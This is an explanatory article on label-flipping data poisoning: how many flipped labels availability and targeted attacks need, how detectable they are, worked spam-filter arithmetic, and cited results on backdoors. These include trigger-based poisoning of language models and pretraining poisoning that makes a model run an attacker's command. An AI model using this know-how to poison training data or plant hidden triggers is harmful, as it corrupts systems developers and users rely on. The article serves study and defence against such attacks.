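# Label-flipping attacks on a model's overall performance: how many labels they need and how easily they are detected

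## Label tampering and attacks on overall performance

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Some attackers add their own examples or alter existing ones. Others change only the labels, which takes little technical skill because anyone with access to the labels can enter wrong ones.

Most classifiers are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects examples, such as emails, and obtains a label for each, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer hopes the model will also classify new emails correctly. During training, the labels are the only standard of correctness, so if a fraudulent message is labelled "legitimate", training pushes the model towards accepting similar messages.

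A label flip replaces the correct label of a training example with a wrong one and leaves the example itself unchanged. Wrong labels also occur without an attacker, because annotators misread examples, get tired or disagree about borderline cases. A single flip looks exactly like one of these ordinary errors, so only the number of wrong labels, or a pattern among them, can point to an attack.

### Who can change a label

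Developers rarely write their own labels. Many buy them from contractors or from crowd workers, who label items for small payments on an online platform. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that thousands of contractors help to improve OpenAI's models and that several had been fired for having AI do the work. The case shows that buyers may not know how their labels were produced, although it did not involve an attack.

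Other labels come from software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of malware classifiers, whose training files often get their labels from anti-virus signatures. Outsiders can submit files to such a system but can't choose the labels, whereas someone who compromised the labelling service would control the label of every file that passed through it.

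Users label data too. Google told the Daily Dot that Gmail's spam filtering was "machine learning powered by user feedback". When a user moves a message out of the spam folder, that click can become a training label, and spammers have accounts too. Bursztein (2018), the leader of Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The NIST taxonomy also mentions attacks on Gmail, but its account is secondhand. It dates them to around 2016 and describes attackers sending millions of emails, without mentioning false reports. Bursztein's account is better evidence because he worked at Google. He doesn't give the number of false reports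 or any loss of accuracy, so the case shows that people attempt label tampering on a large scale, but not whether they succeed.

Microsoft described a similar scheme in a lawsuit some years earlier. Scarrow (2010) explained in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* that the defendants had allegedly opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint alleged that up to 200,000 messages a day were moved from junk folders to inboxes. It also alleged that an associate of the main defendant cited the resulting statistics as proof that the messages were wanted, and that this persuaded Microsoft to unblock them. If these allegations are true, the false labels misled the company's staff as well as its filter.

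Attackers can submit false labels from accounts they have taken over instead of opening their own. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of user votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from compromised accounts. Existing detection methods missed this, but a new method that grouped accounts by their behaviour identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Examining accounts may also help detect false labels in other datasets that record who supplied each label.

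### Availability attacks and targeted attacks

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system reliably. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the outputs they want. The third category, privacy compromise, concerns leaks of information and is not relevant to label flipping. Poisoning can serve either of the first two goals. Availability poisoning typically causes "indiscriminate degradation of the ML model on all samples", while targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a small number of inputs. The report treats backdoor attacks separately. In these, the attacker teaches the model to err whenever an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in an image.

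A simpler division is enough for judging label flips. An availability attack is meant to lower a model's performance on inputs in general, so that the model is no longer fit for use. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists "untargeted" and "indiscriminate" as other names for it. A targeted attack is meant to cause a specific error on chosen inputs, on one class, or on inputs carrying a trigger (as in a backdoor attack), while the model otherwise works normally.

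By this standard the email cases are closer to targeted attacks, because a spammer wants spam delivered and gains nothing when the filter also discards legitimate mail. The other real incidents in the NIST taxonomy also do not include a clear case of label flips meant to ruin a model. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it, and Microsoft took it offline after less than 24 hours. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, attackers submitted variants of one ransomware family to get that family misclassified. Most of what researchers know about availability attacks by label flipping therefore comes from experiments and mathematics.

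Vassilev and colleagues write that label flipping "may require a large percentage of poisoning samples to mount an availability attack", meaning an attack on a model's overall performance. They also write that availability attacks in general are "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics", because these metrics fall so far. The metrics include accuracy (the share of answers that are right), precision (for a spam filter, the share of flagged emails that really are spam) and recall (the share of spam that it flags). If both statements hold, flipping labels is a poor way to ruin a model, because the attacker must change many labels and the resulting drop in performance usually reveals the attack.

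These claims need testing because neither has a number or a citation behind it, and a defender cannot plan with them as they stand. In the same passage, Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can choose poisoned samples by solving an optimisation problem, which may require knowledge of the model and its training data, but they do not say how much this would lower the percentage needed. The claim about metrics is nearly true by definition for an attacker who wants a large loss, since the metrics measure that loss. It is much less secure if the attacker would settle for two points of accuracy, or if the developer has never trained an untampered version for comparison. Vassilev and colleagues add that detection during testing or deployment may be less desirable than prevention during training.

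*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested the effect of flipping 5% to 20% of the labels in two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. With 5% of the digit labels flipped, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, ending at 87.65%. Linear models degraded most, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, stayed comparatively stable. The paper describes the degradation as visible, which it was to people who could compare the poisoned model's score with the clean model's. A developer who saw only 87.65% might well have attributed it to the difficulty of the task. Targeted flips can require far fewer labels and be harder to notice. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 labels, or 0.5% of the total, made a vehicle classifier mistake trucks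 for cars 95.7% of the time, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

### What limits the attacker

The flip rate, written η, is the share of all training labels that the attacker has changed. Write access is the share of training examples whose labels the attacker is able to change. Write access caps the flip rate, and an attacker who hopes to go unnoticed will usually stay well below the cap. If a contractor labels a fifth of a dataset and flips one in four of those labels, write access is 20% and η is 5%. An error rate of 5% across the whole dataset may look like carelessness, but a quarter of the contractor's own labels are wrong, so the attack is much easier to detect by comparing contractors than by checking only the overall rate.

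Developers can restrict write access directly. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user, so that no small group accounts for a large part of the data. Attackers respond by creating more accounts, as the Hotmail and vote-gaming cases suggest, and the defence then works only as well as the provider can tell real users from fake ones.

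An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the system. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing. Gray-box attacks lie in between, and researchers often assume that the attacker lacks the training set but has data of the same kind. An attacker who flips labels at random, without regard to which examples matter most to the model, needs to know only the correct labels. Using an optimisation method to choose the flips that do the most damage at a given flip rate requires either white-box access or a substitute model on which to select them, in the hope that they will also damage the real model. White-box attackers are probably rare in practice, but researchers study them because a pipeline that withstands the best-informed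 attacker should withstand the others.

### Flipping labels and injecting examples

Many published poisoning figures are for attacks that add new examples to the training set rather than change the labels of existing ones. The terminology makes this easy to miss. NIST's glossary defines label flipping as an attack in which the attacker can only change labels, but the main text describes an attacker who "generates training examples with incorrect or altered labels", which also covers adding examples. The NIST statement about a large percentage of poisoning samples comes directly after that broader description. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between attacks on labels, inputs, and both, but they also define data poisoning in general as the injection of malicious samples.

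Flipping a label adds a wrong example and removes a correct one, while inserting a wrongly labelled example leaves the correct ones in place. Flipping 100 labels in a set of 1,000 correctly labelled examples makes 10% of the set wrong and leaves 900 correct examples. Adding 100 wrongly labelled examples instead keeps all 1,000 correct ones and makes 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%, wrong. (Some papers would still call this 10%, counting against the original set.) If the training set contains 20 almost identical newsletters, all labelled legitimate, and the model follows the majority, an attacker needs to flip 11 labels to make "spam" the majority label, or add 21 copies labelled "spam" if they can only add examples.

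Injection lets the attacker design the example, an advantage that often outweighs this. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that used spam written to contain long sequences of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real correspondence. Every label in such an attack can be correct, so checking labels would not reveal it. An attacker who can only flip labels has to work with the emails already in the training data. An injection figure therefore cannot be used as a flip rate, and if the injected examples were purpose-built, it may make flipping look more powerful than it is.

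### A spam filter as the running example

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 50,000 emails, half of them spam. Ordinary labeling errors have made 3% of the labels, or 1,500, wrong before any attack. Trained on this untampered data, the filter has a true accuracy of 95%, measured against the correct labels of new emails. An attacker's flips add to the existing label errors.

| Flip rate η | Labels flipped | Wrong labels in total | Share of labels wrong |
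|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,500 | 3% |
| 1% | 500 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 4,000 | 8% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 6,500 | 13% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 11,500 | 23% |

These calculations assume that the attacker flips only correct labels, as the definition requires. An attacker who flipped 5,000 labels at random, without reading the emails, would accidentally correct about 150 existing mistakes and leave 12.4% of the labels wrong.

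The company first has to decide how much damage matters. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 94% raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 60 per 1,000 emails, and a fall to 90% raises it to 100. At 50%, the filter does no better than a coin toss. The kind of mistake matters too, since losing an invoice usually does more harm than letting through an advertisement. The tolerable loss of accuracy therefore depends on how the filter is used.

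The next step is to find how many flips would cause that loss. Experiments with random and chosen flips give only estimates, but a certificate is a proof that a prediction, or a model's accuracy, cannot change by more than a stated amount under a stated number of flips.

The company can then ask which check would detect that many flips. It might run a random audit, relabelling a random sample of the training set and counting disagreements with the recorded labels. It might try label sanitisation, finding suspicious labels and correcting or deleting them before training. Or it might test the finished filter against trusted labels, which it has verified and the attacker could not change. A check's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when tampering of a stated size is present, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises one when there is no tampering. Ordinary label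 errors make it hard to combine high power with a low false alarm rate. At a flip rate of 1%, an audit of 1,000 emails would find about 40 wrong labels on average, compared with about 30 in a dataset without tampering.

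## Why general damage takes more labels than a specific error

To lower a spam filter's accuracy by ten percentage points, an attacker has to change its answer on a tenth of all email, but getting one sender's messages through requires changing it on only a tiny share. The number of training labels the attacker has to flip depends mainly on the share of email affected, and a short calculation can estimate it roughly.

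### Counting the flips

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to a new input and gives it their most common label. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that image-recognition networks tend to give the same answer as such a classifier. The researchers changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network still classified almost every test digit correctly when the wrong labels were spread at random, but accuracy fell to about 80% when they were concentrated in clusters of similar digits. An annotator who labels every poodle as a cat would cause concentrated errors like these.

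Take a region of similar inputs that holds a share *p* of the training examples, all with correct labels. Flipping slightly less than half of those labels changes nothing, because the correct label is still the most common. Flipping slightly more than half reverses the answer for the whole region, at a flip rate of about *p*/2. If new inputs fall in the region as often as training examples do, accuracy drops by *p*. Lowering accuracy by an amount Δ therefore takes a flip rate of

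η ≈ Δ/2.

Each additional 1% of labels flipped lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Drory and colleagues relabelled every example in their clusters, which is about twice as many flips as the calculation requires. For the company with 50,000 training emails, the numbers of flips required are as follows.

| Attacker's aim | Share of emails whose answer must change | Labels to flip | Flip rate η |
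|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 95% to 50% | 45% | 11,250 | 22.5% |
| Accuracy from 95% to 85% | 10% | 2,500 | 5% |
| Accuracy from 95% to 94% | 1% | 250 | 0.5% |
| Wrong answers on one subgroup | 0.1% | 25 | 0.05% |

The calculation assumes that the labels in each region are clean. If a region really contains both classes, each flipped label still causes the same average loss of accuracy. Suppose 70% of the emails in a region are spam and 30% are legitimate. The attacker needs to flip only 20% of the labels there, but the filter's accuracy in the region then falls by only 40 points, from 70% to 30%. Ordinary label errors, by contrast, reduce the number of flips needed for the same loss. If every email in the region is spam and annotators mislabelled 20% of them, flipping another 30% makes the filter wrong on all of them. With the company's 3% of wrong labels spread evenly, the ten-point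 loss takes about 2,350 flips instead of 2,500.

The attacker also needs to be able to change enough labels within the same region. A contractor who labels a random fifth of the emails controls about a fifth of the labels in every region, which is too few to change the majority in any large one. Someone who labels all the email from certain senders can easily change the majority in the regions where those emails fall. When there are more than two classes, the attacker needs fewer flips if they all go to the same wrong label, because that label then overtakes the correct one sooner.

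### Learners that do not follow the local majority

The other assumption is that the learner is flexible enough to give one small region its own answer. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied this formally in *Fragile Giants*, using a learner that makes as few training mistakes as possible and whose answer for each subgroup depends only on that subgroup's labels. Such a learner must choose each subgroup's most common label, so flipping more than half of a subgroup's labels makes it give the wrong answer there.

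Real models only approximate this. In experiments on online comments, Gupta and colleagues flipped two thirds of the labels in chosen subgroups. On a subgroup of 314 comments, accuracy fell by 82 percentage points in a medium-sized language model but by only 2 points in a very small one. The smallest subgroups were hard to attack whichever model was used, with accuracy falling by 4 points on average. The researchers had defined the subgroups by theme, and comments on the same theme were apparently not similar enough for the models to give them the same answer. The figure of 25 flips in the table is therefore more plausible for near-identical newsletters from one sender than for, say, all emails about pensions.

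A linear classifier separates the classes with a single straight boundary, so it cannot easily make an exception for one region. When Gupta and colleagues attacked one cluster of artificial data, the boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved, because correctly labelled points from neighbouring clusters held it in place. An attacker who can add points is less constrained. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports tests that cut a linear classifier's accuracy on one compact subgroup to 2.8% by adding as many mislabelled points as a stronger attack had needed. In the same paper, this method became much less effective as the subgroup grew towards the whole population.

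Rigidity can also make a learner more fragile than the two-for-one estimate suggests. Logistic regression minimises a penalty that grows with an example's distance on the wrong side of the boundary, rather than the number of training mistakes. One mislabelled example 20 units over the boundary therefore adds about as much to the total penalty as 15 that are one unit over. A few extreme examples can shift the whole boundary, and accuracy can fall by more than two points for each percentage point of labels flipped.

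### What targeted attacks have cost

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a vehicle classifier classified nearly all trucks as cars after 48 labels were flipped. It sorted sound recordings into six classes, and cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. The training set contained about 182 trucks, so 48 flips changed about a quarter of the truck labels. Doubling the number of flips did not make the attack more successful.

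A quarter is well short of the half that the calculation requires. This is likely because there were about thirty cars for every truck, so a truck recording probably already had many correctly labelled cars among its nearest neighbours before the attack. The untampered classifier's accuracy was also only 87.6%, about three points better than always answering "car".

*Poisoned Acoustics* also gives a bound that explains why such an attack barely lowers overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common each class is. If the damage stays within one class, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share, whatever the model or the method of attack. For trucks, the limit is 2.7 percentage points.

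The 48 flips left measured overall accuracy unchanged, although misclassifying 95.7% of the trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points if the classifier had recognised them all beforehand. It may have recognised few of them, or other classes may have improved by chance. The paper also lists 192 flipped truck labels at its highest flip rate, more than the number of trucks in the training set. Its exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, but the bound is arithmetic and does not depend on them.

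Researchers once thought that backdoor attacks required control of as much training data as availability attacks. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that both required a relatively large part of it, such as 10% or 20%. Their attack fell between the two categories because it targeted a whole subgroup of natural inputs. By adding 126 mislabelled images to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they produced a 74% error rate on one subgroup and left accuracy elsewhere about the same.

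The estimate for backdoors is now out of date. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presented FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. Flipping 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, or 2%, made a network assign 99.4% of truck images carrying the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The trigger worked 87.2% of the time with 500 flips and 12.4% of the time with 150.

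Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack to test ways of finding the flipped labels. At a flip rate of 3%, the trigger worked on 99.7% of the truck images, and clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% without flips. For three other pairs of classes, success ranged from 94% to 99%. The attack was less successful in some other setups. With 1,500 flips, Jha and colleagues reached 69.5% on another type of network, and only 29.9% with a trigger that altered three pixels. A corner-patch trigger worked 99.9% of the time for Jha and colleagues, who placed it in four corners, but 32.4% of the time for Dey and Islam, who placed it in one.

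By the two-for-one estimate, 1,500 flips aimed at general damage would lower accuracy by about six points. FLIP used the same number to control the model's predictions on nearly every triggered image from one class. The local majority does not explain this success, because no training image carried the trigger. The attack relies on how the network generalises from the flipped images to the trigger.

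Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, tested a targeted attack that uses more labels. They trained a classifier to distinguish damaging from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random damaging variant above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Flipping the label of every variant in one part of the protein, the BRCT domain, reduced AUROC there from 0.849 to 0.415. In the RING domain, whose labels they left alone, AUROC fell only to 0.791. When they flipped the RING labels instead, AUROC fell to 0.649 in RING and 0.789 in BRCT.

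The damage was mostly limited to the region where labels were flipped, but it took many flips. The BRCT domain held 1,736 of the 3,644 variants, so flipping all of its labels meant flipping 48% of all labels. Performance in the domain did not collapse once half of its labels were wrong. AUROC there was still 0.732 with 60% of them flipped and 0.576 with 80%. The classifier was a logistic regression, which applies one rule to the whole gene, and the correct labels outside the domain presumably kept that rule from changing much.

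### Why 250 documents can be enough for a language model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted documents into the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

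These documents were insertions, so the result does not give a flip rate. It is compatible with the two-for-one estimate, in which the number of flips grows with the dataset, because the two attacks compete with different amounts of clean data. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the 250 documents supply nearly all the evidence about what should follow it, and a billion more clean documents would add almost nothing to contradict them. Examples of common behaviour appear throughout the training data, and their number grows with the dataset. If the spam company expanded its training set from 50,000 to 5 million emails, a ten-point loss would take about 250,000 flips instead of 2,500.

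Koilakos and colleagues observed this competition directly when they inserted three triggers into the training data of a DNA model. Two worked, but the third never did, even when poisoned sequences made up 2% of the training data. The failed trigger ended in a short DNA sequence that occurred about 31 million times in the clean data, usually followed by something other than the attacker's text. The model saw about 0.9 poisoned occurrences of that sequence for every 1,000 clean ones, compared with about 4 per 1,000 for each of the triggers that worked.

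General damage to a language model appears to take far more data than a specific error does. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that when 5% of the training data was random noise, the model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 0.2%. Even 20% noise did not make training collapse. Five per cent is about 30,000 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed for a triggered fault in their largest model. The comparison is rough, because random noise is not designed to do harm, and a deliberate attacker could probably do more damage with the same amount of data.

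Theory also explains why a trigger can leave ordinary performance intact. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron trained on idealised data, in which some examples carry both a trigger and a wrong label. The neuron learns the trigger as a separate feature. For a given trigger, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so cutting the share to a tenth cuts the loss to about a hundredth. FLIP's accuracy loss of about three points shows that flipping labels on ordinary images, without the trigger, has a more noticeable effect on ordinary performance.

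The figure of 250 does not hold for every triggered fault. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the training text to make a model run an attacker's command whenever a rare string appeared. The attack succeeded on only 10.5% of test prompts, with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues had noted that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones might need more data.

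### Rare classes and single-purpose systems

The table shows how many labels an attacker must flip to lower overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of some systems. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on 50,000 transactions, of which 50 are fraudulent. Making the detector classify fraud as honest takes about 25 flips, or fewer if honest transactions already surround the fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 points, but the detector no longer catches fraud, which is its only purpose. This is technically a targeted attack, since it affects one class, but for the bank it has the effect of an availability attack.

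Balanced accuracy would reflect the damage because it is the average of the accuracies on each class, however rare the class is. It falls by up to 50 points if the model misclassifies every fraud case. If the six-class vehicle classifier misclassifies every truck, balanced accuracy falls by up to 16.7 points, compared with 2.7 for overall accuracy.

Common classes take more flips to attack. Half of the spam company's training emails are spam, so making the filter accept all spam would take about 12,500 flips, more than it would take to reduce the filter to the accuracy of a coin toss. But a spammer with a single campaign to deliver needs to flip only the labels of emails that resemble it.

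## Estimating the damage from random flips

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can flip labels at random, but most of those flips have no effect. An attacker who concentrates flips on a group of similar emails reverses the filter's answer for that group once half its labels are wrong. Random flips affect every group at about the same rate, so the correct label usually keeps its majority in each one.

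### Why the correct answer survives

Take emails of one kind, of which a share *p* are really spam. The attacker flips each label with probability η, whatever the email. The training set then shows "spam" for the spam that kept its label, *p*(1 − η), and for the legitimate emails that lost theirs, (1 − *p*)η. Together these give

observed share of spam = η + (1 − 2η)*p*.

If *p* is above one half and η is below one half, the observed share is also above one half. With *p* at 70% and η at 20%, 62% of the training examples are labelled spam, so "spam" is still the better answer. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, applied this to decision trees, which sort examples into groups by a series of questions and give each group its majority label. They proved that, with enough data, several common tree-building methods learn the same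 tree from randomly flipped labels as from clean ones.

Random flips do even less damage when there are more classes, because the flipped labels are spread over more wrong classes. If a fraction η of the labels in each of K classes is flipped evenly to the other classes, the correct label keeps a share of 1 − η and each wrong label gets η/(K − 1). The correct label remains the most common as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain neural networks can reach the best possible accuracy at any flip rate below this limit, but only as the amount of data grows without bound.

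The argument also assumes that the filter picks the more likely label. Suppose instead that the company blocks an email only when its spam probability exceeds 90%, to avoid losing invoices. After random flips at rate η, the share of emails labeled spam is at most 1 − η, even among unmistakable spam. At a flip rate of 10%, a filter that had learned these shares accurately would block nothing.

### What the remaining labels are worth

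Random flips make the majority label harder to detect. In the group with 70% spam, "spam" leads "legitimate" by 40 percentage points. Randomly flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies this lead by 1 − 2η, so it falls to 24 points at η = 20% and to 8 points at η = 40%. Halving the lead quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

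Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the corresponding theorem, which Angluin and Laird first proved in 1988. A learner chooses, from a finite set of |H| candidate rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels. If one of the candidates is perfectly correct, the chosen rule has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of labels reaches

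m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The flip rate appears only in the last factor, so n labels with a flip rate of η are roughly as useful as n(1 − 2η)² clean labels.

| Flip rate η | Clean labels that 50,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 48,000 |
| 5% | 40,500 |
| 10% | 32,000 |
| 20% | 18,000 |
| 30% | 8,000 |
| 40% | 2,000 |

Ordinary label errors reduce this margin. If the company's 3% of wrong labels are also random, its untampered set is equivalent to about 44,000 clean labels, and flipping a random 20% of the labels reduces that to about 15,900.

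Ghosh and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in artificial data. To reach 95% accuracy, a decision tree needed 400 training examples at a flip rate of 20% and 4,000 at 40%. This tenfold increase is close to the ninefold increase the formula predicts.

How much accuracy the company would lose depends on how much its filter still gains from extra data. The company can measure this before any attack by training a second filter on a random 18,000 of its emails and comparing the two filters' accuracy. If the second is almost as accurate, randomly flipping 20% of the labels should do little harm, provided the model is of a kind that follows the majority label.

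### Flips in one direction

An attacker does better by flipping only one class. Suppose they relabel a random fraction *q* of the spam as legitimate and leave the legitimate mail alone. In a group where a share *p* is spam, the observed share falls to (1 − *q*)*p*. The filter flags the group only if this exceeds one half, which means

*p* > 1/(2(1 − *q*)).

| Spam relabelled as legitimate, *q* | Flip rate η | True spam probability needed for a flag |
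|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 100%, so the filter flags nothing |

At *q* = 50% the attacker has flipped 12,500 labels and the filter accepts every email, so its accuracy falls to 50%. An attacker flipping labels in both directions would need 25,000 flips to lower accuracy that far. The filter can also fail suddenly. If most spam is easy to recognize, the filter still catches nearly all of it at *q* = 40% but none at *q* = 50%. A developer who tested flipping 10% and 20% of all labels (*q* = 20% and 40%) would therefore see little damage and might wrongly conclude that flipping 25% (*q* = 50%) was safe too.

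A developer who knew *q* could reverse this damage by lowering the filter's threshold from 50% to 50% × (1 − *q*). This would restore the original decisions because (1 − *q*)*p* still rises with *p*, so the filter still ranks emails in the right order. The attack also halves the number of emails labelled "spam", which the developer can detect by counting the labels in each class.

With many classes, changing all the flipped labels in a class to the same wrong label has a similar effect. The wrong label overtakes the correct one when 50% of the class's labels are flipped, instead of 90%.

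### Simple models in experiments

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* shows how much the damage from random flips depends on the model, using images of digits and clothing. It used 8,000 training images and 2,000 clean test images from each collection, and replaced randomly selected training labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

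| Model | Images | η = 5% | η = 10% | η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Digits | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Logistic regression | Clothing | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | Digits | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Linear support vector machine | Clothing | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | Digits | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | Clothing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

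Each figure comes from a single run, and chance can move accuracy on 2,000 images by half a point or more. This probably explains why the forest appears to lose less accuracy on clothing with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. The gap between the forest and the linear models is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same gap on a public dataset of 4,601 emails. At a flip rate of 20%, a random forest's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.5% and a support vector machine's fell from 89.7% to 83.4%. At 40%, the forest's accuracy was 88.7% and the support vector machine's was 69.2%.

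Each tree in a forest takes a majority vote within each group of examples, and the forest then takes a majority vote among its trees, so scattered errors mostly cancel. This works only if the groups are large enough. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, 50 examples per group were enough for flip rates up to 30%, but very small groups made a tree fragile even with 20,000 training examples.

A few extreme wrong labels can shift a support vector machine's boundary, as they can with logistic regression, and more data doesn't necessarily help. Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial problem with 40,000 examples, 90% of them in one class, that a straight line could separate perfectly. At a flip rate of 20%, the support vector machine's accuracy was 90%, no better than always choosing the common class. The table of equivalent clean labels therefore understates the damage to models of this type.

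Some published accuracy losses are probably much too large because researchers measured them against flipped test labels. Diochnos shows that if labels are flipped at random at a rate of η, a model with a true error of *e* disagrees with them at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)*e*. A spam filter with a true error of 5% would appear to have an error of 23% on test labels with a 20% flip rate, even if the attack had not harmed it. Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023) reported in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS* that a network-intrusion detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 78% with 20% of labels flipped and to 29% with 70% flipped. An undamaged detector would get almost exactly these scores against flipped test labels, since 98% × 0.8 is 78% and 98% × 0.3 is 29%. The paper describes flipping only training labels, so this explanation is an inference, but the reported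 figures are not safe evidence of damage.

### Networks that memorise

A model that copies the label of the single most similar training example is the opposite extreme from a majority vote. It repeats each wrong label for every new email nearby, so its error, this time measured against the correct answers, also becomes about η + (1 − 2η)*e*. At a flip rate of 20%, such a filter would fall from 95% to 77% accuracy, or 0.9 points for each 1% of labels flipped, compared with two points when the attacker concentrates the flips.

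Neural networks can memorise labels in this way. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, with a random one. A network learned all the random labels, and its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely, did not reliably prevent this.

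The researchers also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks again learned every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share randomised. They kept some accuracy until all the labels were random. A random label is correct one time in ten, so randomising all of them gives a flip rate of 90%, the theoretical limit. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the result means that the structure of deep networks alone does not stop them from fitting nonsense, not that they cannot generalise.

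With enough data, networks can perform well despite wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled digit in a training set. About 89% of all labels were then wrong, but a network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten randomly labelled examples for each clean one.

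Rolnick and colleagues added examples and kept the clean ones, so these percentages don't show what flip rate a fixed dataset could tolerate. Another of their experiments is more useful for that, because it measured how many labels a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on digits. The network needed 22,000 labels, 2,000 of them clean, when 82% of the total were wrong, and 510,000 labels, 10,000 of them clean, when 88% were wrong. This 23-fold increase in the total is close to the 21-fold increase that the ten-class version of the sample-size formula predicts. The standard digit collection has only 60,000 training images, so flipping 88% of its labels would probably ruin the network even though the theoretical limit is 90%. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the best training settings for each level of noise, which a developer unaware of an attack would have no reason to do.

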